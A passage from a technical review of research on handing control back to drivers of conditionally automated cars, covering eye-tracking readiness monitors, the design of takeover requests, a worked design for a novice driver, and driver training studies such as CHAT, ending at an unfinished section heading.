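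Gonçalves fitted the model to 31 emergencies from the Leeds fog experiment, using only drivers who could not see the road during automation. The model's predictions of when drivers began to avoid the collision were off by an average of 0.50 seconds, compared with 0.91 seconds for a model that ignored where they looked. It has seven adjustable constants and the simpler model has three, but it still did better in a comparison that penalises extra constants. He tested both models on the same 31 emergencies he fitted them to, so the errors would probably be larger with new drivers. He left out every emergency that ended in a collision because the model predicts when a driver acts, not whether the driver acts in time.

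A car could not use this model to judge a driver before a takeover request, because the model needs the glances that follow the request. The model helps explain what a good glance does, and a designer could use it to compare how much different messages demand of the driver. During the handover, a car could in principle follow the driver's glances and estimate how close she is to acting. Nobody has tested this on drivers whose data were not used to build the model.

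### How the estimate goes wrong

The system can fail at the first step, finding the eyes. Some sunglasses block the infrared light the camera relies on, ordinary glasses reflect it, and a hand or a cup can hide the face. When a driver looks down at a phone, her eyelids may cover her pupils. Software can use head direction instead, but people can look from the road to their lap while barely moving their heads.

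Laboratory studies can discard bad recordings, but a car on the road has to judge every driver. Wan and colleagues kept 108 of their 168 takeovers, from only 27 of their 42 drivers, even though everyone wore eye-tracking glasses indoors. Gonçalves dropped three of 30 drivers because of poor tracking and filled gaps of less than half a second with estimated positions. Wang and colleagues lost 70 of 882 takeovers to missing eye or body data. Published accuracies therefore describe only the drivers whom the equipment could track. They may be too high even for those drivers if tracking fails most when a driver slumps, closes her eyes or looks down. Wan and colleagues excluded recordings for their quality, not for the driver's performance, but this could still bias the results if poor recordings and poor performance tend to occur together.

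The carmaker therefore has to decide what the car does when it cannot detect the driver's eyes. If the car treats the driver as ready, it will miss some who are asleep behind dark glasses, but otherwise it will repeatedly warn everyone who wears them.

A good recording can also mislead, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The clearest case is in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, where some drivers hit an object they were looking at. Judged by percent road centre, they would have counted as attentive. *Highly automated driving* recommends adding eye tracking to tests of ability, but warns of the same "look-but-fail-to-see" problem.

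Mental tasks do have some effect on eye movements. *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, a companion paper by Wang, Shi and colleagues on the same 42 drivers, reports that spoken tasks changed the number of fixations and saccades and the angle between fixations, even though the tasks left the drivers' eyes free. These differences are between two-minute averages, whereas a car would have to recognise them in one person within seconds. It would also have to tell them apart from the effects of other states. *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, a review, lists drowsiness, fatigue, anger and frustration among the states that affect a takeover.

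#### A false "ready" and a false alarm

Every threshold produces two kinds of mistake: a false "ready", which passes a driver who then fails, and a false alarm, which flags one who would have coped. Two experiments give enough detail to count both. The count for Zeeb and colleagues treats the high-risk group as not ready and the low-risk group as ready, and leaves out the group in between. *Highly automated driving* used ability tests and annual mileage instead of gaze.

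| | Judged ready, but collided | Judged not ready, but avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Zeeb and colleagues (glances) | 5 of 33 | 11 of 20 |
| *Highly automated driving* (abilities and mileage) | 20 of 70 | 13 of 43 |

The error rates partly reflect how hard the researchers made the emergencies, and an ordinary takeover would produce far fewer collisions. False alarms are more of a problem when failures are rare. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests reach a driver who isn't ready, and that the monitor catches 90 per cent of these drivers and passes 90 per cent of those who are ready. It will flag 45 drivers correctly and 95 wrongly, and pass five who aren't ready. If the carmaker moves the threshold so that the monitor passes 98 per cent of ready drivers but catches only 70 per cent of unready ones, false alarms fall to 19 and missed drivers rise to 15.

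A monitor that runs throughout the journey has more chances to be wrong. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent each minute, a driver has about a one in three chance of at least one in a 40-minute jam. She may learn to ignore the alarms or cover the camera. The strength of evidence the car should require therefore depends on how it will respond. It can sound a soft chime on weak evidence because a mistaken chime does little harm, but it needs strong evidence before stopping in a motorway lane, which is dangerous in itself.

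### Would the threshold suit a novice?

If researchers set the readiness threshold using experienced drivers, it may not fit novices, and the more likely error is to rate an unready novice as ready. A camera would have rated the novice and experienced drivers in Toronto alike, although the novices less often prepared to act. A model that rewards mirror checks might make the opposite error and flag novices as unready more often, though some of those flags would be correct.

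Nobody appears to have set a readiness threshold using experienced drivers and then counted how often it wrongly classed novices as ready or unready. The prediction studies included few new drivers, if any. Zeeb and colleagues' participants had held a licence for 24 years on average, so their finding that three groups did not differ significantly in annual mileage shows little about people in their first year of driving. Wan and colleagues found that experience contributed 10 per cent to their model's predictions, but their least experienced group included everyone with one to 12 years of driving. Wang and colleagues accepted only people who had held a licence for at least a year and driven 5,000 kilometres in the past year. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists driving experience among the individual differences that prediction methods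 still handle poorly.

The car might not need to know how experienced its driver is. Driver characteristics added so little to the predictions in the Delft experiment that Liang and colleagues suggest monitoring a driver's mental state may work better than profiling her. If a novice feels overloaded and her eyes reveal it, one threshold could work for all drivers. But a novice who does not recognise a hazard may not feel overloaded, so the threshold could miss that she is not ready.

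Personalised models adjust to each driver, and the AAA Foundation considers them promising. A car could learn a new driver's usual glances within a few days, but those glances may not be safe. Learning which glances are safe would also require data on how her takeovers went, and she may get a takeover request only once every few weeks.

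## Designing the takeover request

Even with a camera monitoring the woman reading in the traffic jam, the car still has to get her attention and give her enough information to act. The designer has to choose which senses to address, what to tell the driver, where to show it, whether to give a milder warning first, and whether to vary any of this between drivers. Poor choices usually lead the driver to miss the request, stare at it for too long, or take the wheel before looking up.

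### Which senses to address

A driver looking down at an article may not see an icon light up. On average, drivers take over more than a second sooner when the request includes a sound or a vibration than when it is only visual. In a driving-simulator experiment in *Your Interface, Your Control*, 29 people typed city names or searched for shapes on a tablet until an icon signalled them to take over. They had seven seconds to do so, and they missed 18 of the 232 requests.

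Sound seems a better choice than vibration if the designer can use only one. *From Distraction to Action* (2024), a study of how to restore drivers' situation awareness, cites an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which drivers reacted faster to sounds than to touch. But a driver may be wearing headphones, which is a reason to add a vibrating seat too. However, in *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays*, Chen, Li and Chen (2026) review experiments that combined visual, sound and touch signals, and find inconsistent benefits for response time, vehicle control and drivers' opinions.

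A more alarming sound is not always better. In an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues, cited in *Your Interface, Your Control*, drivers responded quickly to requests on straight roads, but on bends they responded more slowly to urgent signals than to non-urgent ones. A designer who uses the same harsh alarm for every takeover also can't use the sound to tell drivers how much time they have.

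### What to tell the driver

A request can contain up to three kinds of information: that the driver must take over, why, and what to do next. The Gothenburg message, "Autopilot ending", contained only the first. That is enough at a motorway exit, but a driver who has to avoid a crash also needs to find the hazard.

A directional takeover request points the driver towards the danger, for example with an arrow. *Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers' gaze behaviour*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, compares these requests with non-directional ones because earlier experiments had found conflicting effects. Directional requests guided drivers' eyes towards hazards and reduced mental demand. However, when the direction was part of the visual display, drivers also looked at the display more often and for longer. The effects on how much drivers looked at the road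 and checked their mirrors varied with the signal's type and location.

Drivers already look down at the instrument cluster when a request arrives, and a more informative picture there gives them more to look at, so an arrow takes up some of the time it is meant to save. An arrow pointing towards the crash would be of limited use to the woman in the jam if it kept her from checking the mirror and seeing the van.

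The car can instead mark the hazards themselves. In *From Distraction to Action*, 36 people rode in a simulated car that drove itself through a city. For three minutes they listened to an audiobook, watched short videos, played a game on a tablet or did none of these. A sound then asked them to take over, seven seconds before a possible collision. The road scene had red circles around everything relevant to driving, red circles around only the key hazards, or no circles. When the scene ended, the participants answered 11 questions about what had been in it and what it meant.

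Among people who had been watching the videos or playing the game, those shown circles around only the key hazards scored highest, followed by those shown circles around everything and then those shown no circles. With only the key hazards circled, people who had been gaming scored about as well as people who had been given no task. The circles made no significant difference for people who had listened to the audiobook or had no task, presumably because they had been able to watch the road.

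This is good evidence that marking too much is worse than marking a little, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The participants never steered or braked, because the car slowed down by itself. Circles may also help people remember the circled objects without helping them decide what to do. A car can circle only what it has detected, so if it is handing over control because glare has blinded its cameras, it may not circle the most important hazard.

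### Where to show it

A head-up display projects information onto the windscreen, so the driver can read it with the road in view. The experiment with the tablet tasks compared a head-up display with a second tablet mounted beside the steering wheel.

| | Head-up display | Tablet beside the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Missed requests | 3 | 15 |
| Average reaction time, when drivers responded | 2.59 s | 2.78 s |
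| Match with an ideal path round the hazard (1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.46 |

The difference in missed requests matters most. The average reaction times look similar only because they leave out the drivers who never responded. Counting each missed request as a seven-second reaction widens the gap to 0.62 seconds. The benefit appeared only on slow city streets, though. On the faster rural roads, drivers reacted slightly later to the head-up display, but the difference was not statistically significant.

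A display in the line of sight can also hold the driver's gaze. Chen, Li and Chen cite an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which some drivers kept looking at graphics overlaid on the road instead of at the hazard during an emergency. Percent road centre would not show whether a driver was looking at the graphics or the hazard.

### One step or two

Designers can spread a warning over time by presenting the parts of a single takeover request one after another, or by giving an early warning well before the request.

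#### Revealing the request in stages

Chen, Li and Chen tested the first approach with augmented reality, in which a head-up display overlays graphics on the real scene. Their 21 participants, aged 20 to 30, watched videos of an automated car approaching a breakdown or roadworks while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The information stayed on screen until the end of a seven-second time budget. In one version, the instruction to take over, the reason and the recommended manoeuvre all appeared at once. In the other, the instruction came first, the reason after 1.5 seconds and the manoeuvre after three. The graphics were either still or animated with pulsing icons and a line flowing along the suggested path.

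| | All at once, still | In stages, still | All at once, animated | In stages, animated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the first look at the information | 1.48 s | 0.28 s | 0.93 s | 0.92 s |
| Rated understanding of what the car intended (1 to 7) | 4.99 | 5.47 | 5.22 | 5.25 |

Staging improved both measures when the graphics were still, but made no significant difference when they were animated. Overall, participants looked at the staged information about half as often (3.2 times compared with 6.5) and rated it easier to use. Each look lasted longer when the graphics were animated, but participants did not first look at them any sooner.

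The researchers recommend further testing of still graphics shown in stages. They acknowledge that participants may have looked at the staged version less often because there was less of it to see. Fewer glances are also not necessarily an improvement. When everything appeared at once, participants looked back and forth between the icons and the surrounding traffic, which the researchers describe as more dispersed attention. In a real takeover, the request is meant to make drivers look at the traffic.

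The participants also did not have to drive, and they had not been doing another task beforehand. A real driver would have to wait three seconds for the recommended manoeuvre, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in that time. Giving the information in stages makes sense if it matches the pace at which people can take it in, but a quick driver may have started to brake before the car suggests changing lanes.

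#### A monitoring request

A monitoring request asks the driver to start watching the road because a takeover may be coming, while the car continues to drive. *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested a request given 30 seconds before the takeover. The 39 participants had held a licence for at least two years. They played a game on a phone for three and a half minutes while a simulated car drove towards a motorway exit, then pressed a button to take over. Each did this six times, three with a monitoring request and three without, and some drives had a slower vehicle ahead.

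| | Without a monitoring request | With a monitoring request |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from the takeover request to looking at the road | 1.97–2.06 s | 0.32–0.43 s |
| Time from the takeover request to pressing the button | 1.3–4.0 s | 0.4–3.4 s |
| Took over before looking at the road | 26 of 117 | 1 of 117 |

The fall from about two seconds to under half a second probably shows that drivers with a monitoring request had prepared, not that they looked up faster. The time was measured from the takeover request, and they had already had 30 seconds' notice by then, so most were probably watching the road.

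The last row shows the stronger result. Without the early warning, drivers took control before looking at the road in more than a fifth of the takeovers, so for a moment neither the driver nor the car was monitoring it. The early warning almost eliminated this. It also made drivers brake and accelerate more gently when they were closing on a slower vehicle, but made no significant difference to how well they kept their lane. In a 2019 experiment by Lu and colleagues, cited in *From Distraction to Action*, drivers who received spoken prompts to monitor the road before the takeover request also performed better than drivers who did not.

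The drawbacks are harder to judge because Li and colleagues did not measure them. The driver loses half a minute of reading for every takeover, which matters little if takeovers are rare but is a nuisance if they come every few minutes. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car also has to identify the problem 833 metres ahead, which is feasible for an exit on its map but not for a crash. The researchers chose 30 seconds partly based on the position of the last sign before a Chinese motorway exit. They tested no other interval, so 15 seconds might work just as well.

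The larger risk is false alarms. In the experiment, a takeover followed every monitoring request. On the road, a car might request attention because lane markings are faint, then detect them clearly again. Drivers who often look up when no takeover follows may stop responding, as they may to takeover requests that seem too early. The case for a monitoring request is therefore strong when a takeover is certain but weak when it is only possible.

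### Whether to adapt to the driver

If drivers differ, a car might adapt the display or the timing to each of them. *Your Interface, Your Control* proposes this based on two experiments, the comparison of displays and another on timing. In the timing experiment, 37 drivers had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over before the car stopped driving itself. They pressed the takeover button after about 2.7, 3.4 and 3.7 seconds respectively, which fits the usual pattern that people take longer when they have more time. They felt more rushed with 4 seconds than with 12, but the time budget made no significant difference to their gaze, speed or steering. This may be because they faced no hazard when the time ran out.

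From these results, the researchers suggest longer time budgets and a head-up display for takeovers without a hazard in complex surroundings. For hazardous takeovers in simple surroundings, they suggest shorter budgets and a display lower down. Their own data give little support to the second recommendation. The head-up display helped in simple surroundings, where they suggest a lower display, and all drivers in hazardous takeovers had the same seven-second budget. "Complex" also meant fast rural roads in the display experiment but busy city streets in the timing experiment.

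Adapting the request to the individual driver would also have little advantage over showing every request on the windscreen. The researchers sorted the 29 drivers in the display experiment into two groups by how they moved their eyes. One group accounted for 14 of the 18 missed requests, 12 of them on the lower display, and reacted faster to the head-up display. The other group reacted equally fast to both. Using the windscreen for everyone would therefore help the first group as much as using it only for them, with little disadvantage to the second. The two groups also overlapped heavily, so a car that tried to tell them apart would often put a driver in the wrong one.

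Adapting the request to the driver is worthwhile only when a setting that helps some drivers harms others, and neither experiment clearly shows this. Sensing the driver's state is also difficult. The researchers tried to estimate mental workload from electrical activity in the brain, but the measure did not distinguish any of the conditions, which they attribute to the movements involved in driving. They did not build or test an adaptive system. Such a system might also be harder to learn if the place and timing of its requests changed from trip to trip.

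### Displays tested on novices

Only one of these experiments compared novices with experienced drivers. He (2020), in *Understanding and Supporting Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, recruited 24 of each in Toronto. The experiment used the same definitions of the two groups, the same Level 2 system and the same kind of foreseeable traffic event as the study of anticipation by He, DeGuzman and Donmez, but everyone had the touchscreen task. Each driver met eight events, four that the car could handle by itself and four in which it needed the driver.

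Each driver used one of three displays:

- The basic display showed whether the automation was on.
- The capability display also showed coloured bars on the road, indicating how hard the car ahead could brake before the automation could no longer cope. If it could not cope, the bars turned red, a "brake" icon appeared and the car beeped.
- The traffic display added a small map on the windscreen with nearby vehicles, the paths they might take and possible conflicts between them.

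| | Basic | Capability | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting or preparing before the event | In between | Least often | Most often |
| Looking at the touchscreen once the first clues were visible | In between | Most | Least |
| Smallest gap in events that needed the driver | Shortest | 0.27 s longer than basic | 0.55 s longer than basic |

The gap is the time the car would need to reach the vehicle in front at its current speed. The capability display helped a little when the driver had to step in, but drivers who used it also learned to wait, and none of them took control or changed the automation's settings before an event began. Drivers still found it more satisfying than the other two displays, so a carmaker relying on customer ratings would have chosen the display that led to the least anticipation.

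Experience made the most difference with the traffic display. Experienced drivers' smallest gap was 0.40 seconds longer with it than with the basic display. No display significantly lengthened novices' smallest gap, although they took fewer long looks at the touchscreen with the traffic display than with the other two. They apparently watched more but made no better use of what they saw. He suggests that experienced drivers understood the map faster and better, which fits the earlier finding that novices may look at the right things without anticipating what will happen next. If so, designers cannot assume that a display that helps the average driver will also help a beginner.

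This is the most direct evidence on designing for inexperience, but it is limited. Only eight novices used each display, and the effect of experience on the gap was barely significant overall (p = 0.045 for its interaction with the display). The displays never made a mistake, and the traffic display would depend on vehicles sharing their positions by radio. The car beeped only after the danger had begun, with no time budget, so the drivers still had to supervise. Level 3 drivers are entitled to wait for the request, so passivity with the capability display is less of a fault for them. The result on novices probably carries over to Level 3, because a driver who has just looked up from an article has even less time to interpret a map.

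### Keeping the driver engaged

These designs all try to regain a driver's attention after it has drifted. In *Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving*, Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues (2021) tried to keep it from drifting so far. They had 88 BMW employees watch for numbers among letters in a moving simulator. To vary where drivers looked, they showed the letters either on a head-up display or on a tablet near the gear lever. To vary what drivers did with their hands, they gave some of them four spells of manual driving, each lasting at least 30 seconds, while for the others the car drove continuously. After 13 minutes, every driver came round a bend at 130 kilometres an hour and received a takeover request when two crashed vehicles were 4.8 seconds ahead.

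Drivers who had used the head-up display put their hands on the wheel sooner. The head-up display and the spells of manual driving each led drivers to switch off the automation sooner and steer more steadily, but only drivers who had both differed significantly from those who had neither. Drivers with both switched off the automation 0.55 seconds earlier, or about 20 metres at that speed, and their steering varied 37 per cent less.

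The result doesn't establish that these drivers were safer, since the eight people who crashed were spread about evenly over the four groups. The manual spells also gave drivers four extra takeovers, so the benefit may come more from practice than from staying engaged. All the participants had driven at least 50,000 kilometres, so the experiment doesn't show whether novices would gain more from the practice or just have four more chances to make a mistake. Drivers rated the most effective combination lowest for both satisfaction and usefulness, although all the ratings were positive. Dillmann and colleagues warn that repeated takeovers without a visible reason might teach drivers to take requests less seriously. Having to drive every few minutes also removes much of the car's benefit for someone who bought a Level 3 car to read in it.

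### A worked design: a novice reading a phone at 100 km/h

Suppose a driver who passed her test a year ago is reading on a handheld phone. The car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres a second, with other vehicles nearby. Its map shows roadworks that close her lane.

The first step is to set the time budget. The model from the meta-analysis of 129 studies gives an average takeover time of 3.25 seconds for a driver holding a phone in traffic. If the spread is as wide as in the worked example on time budgets, 95 per cent of such drivers respond within 6.3 seconds. Stopping gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs a further buffer of 4.6 seconds, which brings the total to about 11 seconds. The estimate includes no extra response time for inexperience, which seems to affect how steadily drivers respond more than how quickly, but it allows for gentle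 braking because inexperienced drivers may be less steady. Eleven seconds is longer than the eight that young drivers needed to regain awareness in the experiment by Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues.

| Time to the roadworks | Distance | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 41 s | 1,140 m | Soft tone, one pulse in the seat, and a voice: "Roadworks ahead. Please watch the road." The reason appears on the head-up display, with a small map of nearby traffic. |
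| 11 s | 310 m | Sharper tone and repeated pulses. The map disappears, and the display shows "Take over" and marks only the closed lane and any vehicle she might hit when changing lanes. |
| 5 s | 140 m | If she has not responded, the car brakes to a stop before the roadworks. |

The monitoring request comes 30 seconds before the takeover request, the interval that Li and colleagues tested. The car can warn her this early because the roadworks are on the map, so the warning will rarely be false. It is mainly meant to get the phone out of her hand and her eyes on the road before she has control. The 11 seconds are still based on the assumption that she ignored it, because she may have gone back to reading.

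The warning combines sound and vibration because the driver is looking at her lap and might be wearing headphones. The message appears on the windscreen because drivers missed far fewer requests there, and because a message in the instrument cluster would pull her eyes down again just as she looks up. The graphics are static, since animation brought no clear benefit, and they mark only the key hazards. Giving the reason with the first warning also avoids the main drawback of staging, which is that useful information can arrive late. By the time she has to act, only the instruction and the hazards remain to be shown.

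The design has no separate arrow, because a directional display attracts extra glances to itself and the marked lane already shows the driver where to look. It gives every driver the same generous warning instead of trying to detect novices. Experienced drivers lose little by this, and if the car misclassified a beginner as experienced, it would give her less help than she needs. The design also doesn't make a novice drive at intervals, because the evidence for that comes from people with far more experience.

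The traffic map is the most doubtful choice. It encouraged anticipation in Toronto and reduced novices' long looks at the touchscreen, but it did not significantly lengthen the gap they kept. The design therefore shows the map only while the car is still driving and the driver has half a minute to make sense of it. If novices in a simulator checked their mirrors less with the map than without it, the designer should remove it.

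## Training drivers to take over

A clearer takeover request or a longer warning helps drivers only if they know how to respond. Training could change what they know about the system's limits, how far they trust it, how often they look up from what they are reading, or how well they take over. *Get Ready for Automated Driving with Mixed Reality* (Sportillo, 2019), a doctoral thesis done partly at the carmaker PSA, argues that the owner's manual and a talk at the dealership may not be enough, because neither lets drivers practise. It also warns that automation can turn experienced drivers back into novices, at least in how they deal with the car.

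### Knowledge, attitude and practice

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, compared three kinds of training. Their 48 participants were 18 to 30 years old, had held a Chinese licence for no more than a year and had driven less than 5,000 kilometres in the past year. None had ever used a system such as adaptive cruise control. Everyone first tried the simulator and met one takeover request. Then each group of 16, half of them women, followed its own programme:

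- The baseline group learned only how to operate the system.
- The knowledge and attitude group also discussed recent crashes involving automated driving, and learned what a Level 3 system cannot do and how a demanding task interferes with a takeover. To change attitudes, the trainers analysed crash videos and explained the driver's legal liability under Chinese rules.
- The practice group did all of this and then rehearsed the takeover in steps. They left the task and scanned the key areas of the road, switched off the automation with the wheel, the brake or a button, and then watched the traffic while choosing a manoeuvre. They repeated this four times in the simulator, and after each attempt the trainers told them how quick and accurate they had been.

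In the test drive that followed, the car asked each driver to take over four times, for roadworks or thick fog, with six or ten seconds' warning. Before the requests, the drivers worked on a side screen. One task was two-digit sums, which they could pause at any time. In the other, numbers appeared at a fixed pace and they had to remember the previous one.

| Compared with the baseline group | Knowledge and attitude | Knowledge, attitude and practice | p for the practice group |
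|---|---|---|---|
| Time from the request to switching off the automation | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter | < 0.001 |
| Share of time looking at the road ahead, before the request | 10.7 points higher | 13.1 points higher | < 0.001 |
| Looks of over 2 s at the task screen | Fewer | Fewer | 0.04 |
| Area scanned during the self-paced task | Larger | Larger | 0.049 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 20) | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower | 0.002 |
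| Rise in heart rate during the takeover | No significant difference | 0.7 beats a minute smaller | 0.04 |
| Average distance from the lane centre | No significant difference | 11 cm smaller | 0.02 |

The clearest benefit of training was that drivers in both trained groups switched off the automation about 0.8 seconds sooner than the baseline group, a difference of almost 30 metres at 120 kilometres an hour. They also looked up sooner. The practice group was no faster than the group that had only learned about takeovers, so the gain came from knowledge or attitude rather than rehearsal. The trial cannot show which, because no group had one without the other. Wang and colleagues favour attitude, citing a 2024 experiment by DeGuzman and Donmez in which drivers took over sooner after training about their responsibilities than after training about the system's limitations.

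Practice made takeovers feel easier, and this result is fairly strong. Its other benefits are less certain. The trial had 19 outcome measures, so about one would be significant by chance, and the p-values for scanning area, long looks and heart rate were all just below 0.05. The drivers who practised stayed closer to the lane centre than the baseline group, but not significantly closer than the knowledge and attitude group. Distance from the lane centre is also hard to interpret at roadworks, where the driver has to leave the lane.

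The result on scanning needs the most caution. Wang and colleagues measured the area of the smallest convex outline enclosing all of a driver's fixations during automated driving, before the takeover request. Training widened this area while drivers did sums but not while they did the fixed-pace task, probably because they could not pause that task to look around. The reported differences between groups are also inconsistent. The practice group's area was 0.21 units larger than the knowledge and attitude group's, which was 0.19 units larger than the baseline group's. The practice group should therefore exceed the baseline by 0.40, but the reported figure is 0.10. The drivers who practised also spent a larger share of their time looking at their mirrors, but the increase was well under one percentage point.

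Wang and colleagues credit the benefits of practice to skill more than to trust, because the three groups' ratings of trust in the automation did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). This is reasonable but not conclusive, since a trial with 16 drivers in each group could have missed a modest difference in trust. The practice group also completed fewer of the self-paced sums than either of the other groups and looked at the task screen less often. Drivers who are less absorbed in a task have less to recover from, so some of the benefit may come from doing less of the task rather than from taking over better.

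### Check, assess, takeover

Researchers at the University of Nottingham took a simpler approach, a routine that drivers can remember under pressure. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, call it CHAT and developed it with the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity:

1. CHeck: look round the car, including the mirrors and the blind spot, and put the seat and anything else in the cabin back in place for driving.
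2. Assess: judge the car's position and speed, and predict what nearby road users will do.
3. Takeover: only then resume physical control.

The routine is meant to get drivers watching the traffic ("on the loop") before they take back control ("in the loop"). It resembles "mirror, signal, manoeuvre", which British learners memorise for manual driving, and its designers hope it will become just as automatic.

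The test involved 24 experienced drivers, who had held a licence for 14 years on average. Eleven watched a narrated 15-minute slide show that explained the levels of automation and the limits of a Level 3 car and introduced CHAT, which they then applied to a drawing of a takeover scene viewed from above. The other 13 spent 15 minutes reading a user manual modelled on a Tesla manual. All of them then practised a handover and began a simulated journey with their own phones, laptops or books. After ten minutes of automated driving on a dual carriageway, the car gave them about a minute's warning to take over, change lanes and leave at the next exit. As the warning began, another car came up behind and tailgated them.

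| | CHAT training | User manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during ten minutes of automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the warning and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the warning to the first look at the road or a mirror | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Time from that look to the last look at the non-driving task | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Saw the tailgating car | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

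These differences are large for 15 minutes of training. The tailgating car is the most informative case because drivers could detect it only in their mirrors, and one driver in the manual group looked in the mirror without noticing it. After taking control, though, the two groups did not differ significantly in acceleration, lane-keeping, steering corrections or closeness to other vehicles. These comparisons were imprecise because drivers could take over at different moments and met different gaps in the traffic. The tailgating car also dropped back once the driver took over, so drivers did not need to have seen it to stay safe.

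Before changing lanes, trained drivers waited 4.3 seconds between their last confirming mirror check and the start of the manoeuvre, compared with 2.2 seconds in the manual group. Shaw and colleagues interpret the longer wait as caution. It could also add risk, because a gap seen in the mirror four seconds earlier may have closed, although the trained drivers also checked their mirrors more often during the manoeuvre.

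The trust results differed from those in Wang's trial. Trust rose significantly over the drive among drivers who had read the manual but stayed level among those trained in CHAT, who also felt more time pressure. Shaw and colleagues consider the CHAT group's response healthy, because drivers who still have a job to do should feel some demand and should not trust the car too easily.

The slide show also taught drivers about their role, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the CHAT routine. It also doesn't show how well CHAT works in an emergency, because the drivers had about a minute to take over. Even those with training took 7.3 seconds on average to look at the road or a mirror, and the woman in the jam has only eight seconds in all. She would probably look up faster under pressure, but a driver who insists on finishing her checks might brake too late. A version of CHAT for urgent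 requests would need to have drivers check the road ahead first, and nobody seems to have tested one.

Both kinds of training also ask more of drivers than SAE International's standard does. The Nottingham slides told drivers that they were responsible for the car's actions throughout the journey and should keep track of the traffic and the route. These drivers' 37.8 mirror checks amount to one every 16 seconds, which is hard to combine with reading an article. The Dutch driving assessors behaved similarly, and kept watching the traffic when they did not have to. If training works mainly by making people supervise the car, it improves takeovers but takes away some of the freedom to do other things that Level 3 offers.

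### What repetition teaches

Drivers also learn by using the system, and their eyes adapt faster than their understanding. In a moving simulator, Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, in *Learning and Development of Mental Models During Interactions with Driving Automation*, had 52 BMW employees switch between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3 in five blocks of six transitions. The researchers counted how often the drivers' eyes moved between the road, the instrument cluster, the controls and the non-driving task before each change was complete. The counts followed the power law of learning, in which each repetition brings less improvement than the one before:

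P(N) = a + b × N^(−c)

Here P is the number of gaze switches in block N, a is the level where P flattens out, b is how far the first block is above that level, and c is the speed of learning. For the change from manual driving to Level 3, the fitted values are a = 24.16, b = 18.53 and c = 2.818. The formula therefore gives 24.16 + 18.53 × 2^(−2.818), or about 26.8 gaze switches, for the second block.

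| Transition | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to Level 2 | 44.1 | 11.6 | 10.4 |
| Manual to Level 3 | 42.7 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 31.3 | 22.9 | 21.8 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 31.6 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

Drivers did most of their learning by the second block, though learning took longest to plateau for the change from Level 3 down to Level 2. Forster and colleagues interpret the fall in switches as more efficient scanning, but they did not account for the time each transition took, so practised drivers may have made fewer switches because they finished sooner.

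The drivers' understanding developed more slowly. After each block, they rated statements whose correct answers were opposite for Level 2 and Level 3. Their answers for the two levels were still moving apart in the fifth block, and some drivers still misunderstood the system at the end. For example, they did not begin to grasp until after the fourth block that the Level 3 system would switch on only if the car was well placed in its lane. Someone who operates the buttons fluently may therefore be unsure which kind of system is driving. The researchers did not analyse the transitions back to manual driving, so the learning curves show how people learn to hand control to the car and only suggest how they learn to take it back.

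*How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019) reports a study of repeated handovers, which led the Nottingham team to develop CHAT. On five consecutive days, 49 experienced drivers made the same half-hour commute in a simulator with a Level 3 system, and brought whatever they wanted to do on the way. At first they swerved in their lane and varied their speed in the ten seconds after taking over, but their control improved significantly over the week.

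But the drivers also paid less attention to the road as the days went on. The share of automated driving time they spent looking at phones, books and laptops rose from about 70 per cent on the first day to over 80 per cent on the fifth. Their trust rose too, despite an unexpected emergency handover on the fourth day. They increasingly used the 60-second warning to finish what they were doing instead of preparing to drive. Practice without instruction thus seems to teach drivers the movements of a takeover while weakening their habit of looking up, so they might take the wheel quickly but be slow to notice nearby traffic.

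The car can counteract some of this. In the same study, Burnett and colleagues gave some drivers a display that prompted them to check for hazards before taking control, and others a display that told them only to take control. Drivers who saw the prompt checked their mirrors more, even in the emergency. Including such a prompt in the takeover request could remind drivers of a routine like CHAT long after the training.

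### Training the eyes alone

If novices search the road too narrowly, one simple remedy might be to train them to move their eyes more. Van Leeuwen, Happee and de Winter tried this in *Investigating the Effect of a Visual Search Task for Simulator-Based Driver Training*, with 30 young drivers who had held a licence for about seven months. Everyone drove four six-minute sessions on an empty rural road. For 14 of them, purple dots slowly appeared beside the road, above the bonnet and below the mirror, and vanished when the driver looked at them. The other 16 drove without dots.

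The trained drivers improved at the task, missing about seven of 29 dots in the first session and two in the last. By the last session, their gaze varied from left to right by about 13 degrees, compared with 10 for the untrained drivers. When both groups then drove through a town with pedestrians, cyclists and hazards but no dots, the difference almost disappeared, with a spread of roughly 13 degrees in both groups (p = 0.64), because the untrained drivers searched more widely once there were things to look for.

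van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that the dots taught nothing about hazards, so drivers learned to move their eyes but not where danger might appear. The training was also short, and with such small groups the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. They add a warning that applies to takeovers: making drivers search more widely when they have no attention to spare may take their eyes off something vital.

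CHAT and the practice in Wang's trial both avoid the first problem by giving each look a purpose. The dots also widened drivers' search under the training conditions, but the benefit disappeared on a different kind of road. Wang and colleagues tested their drivers in the simulator where they had practised, so their results don't yet show whether the benefit of their training carries over to a different kind of road.

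### How long it lasts and whether it reaches the road

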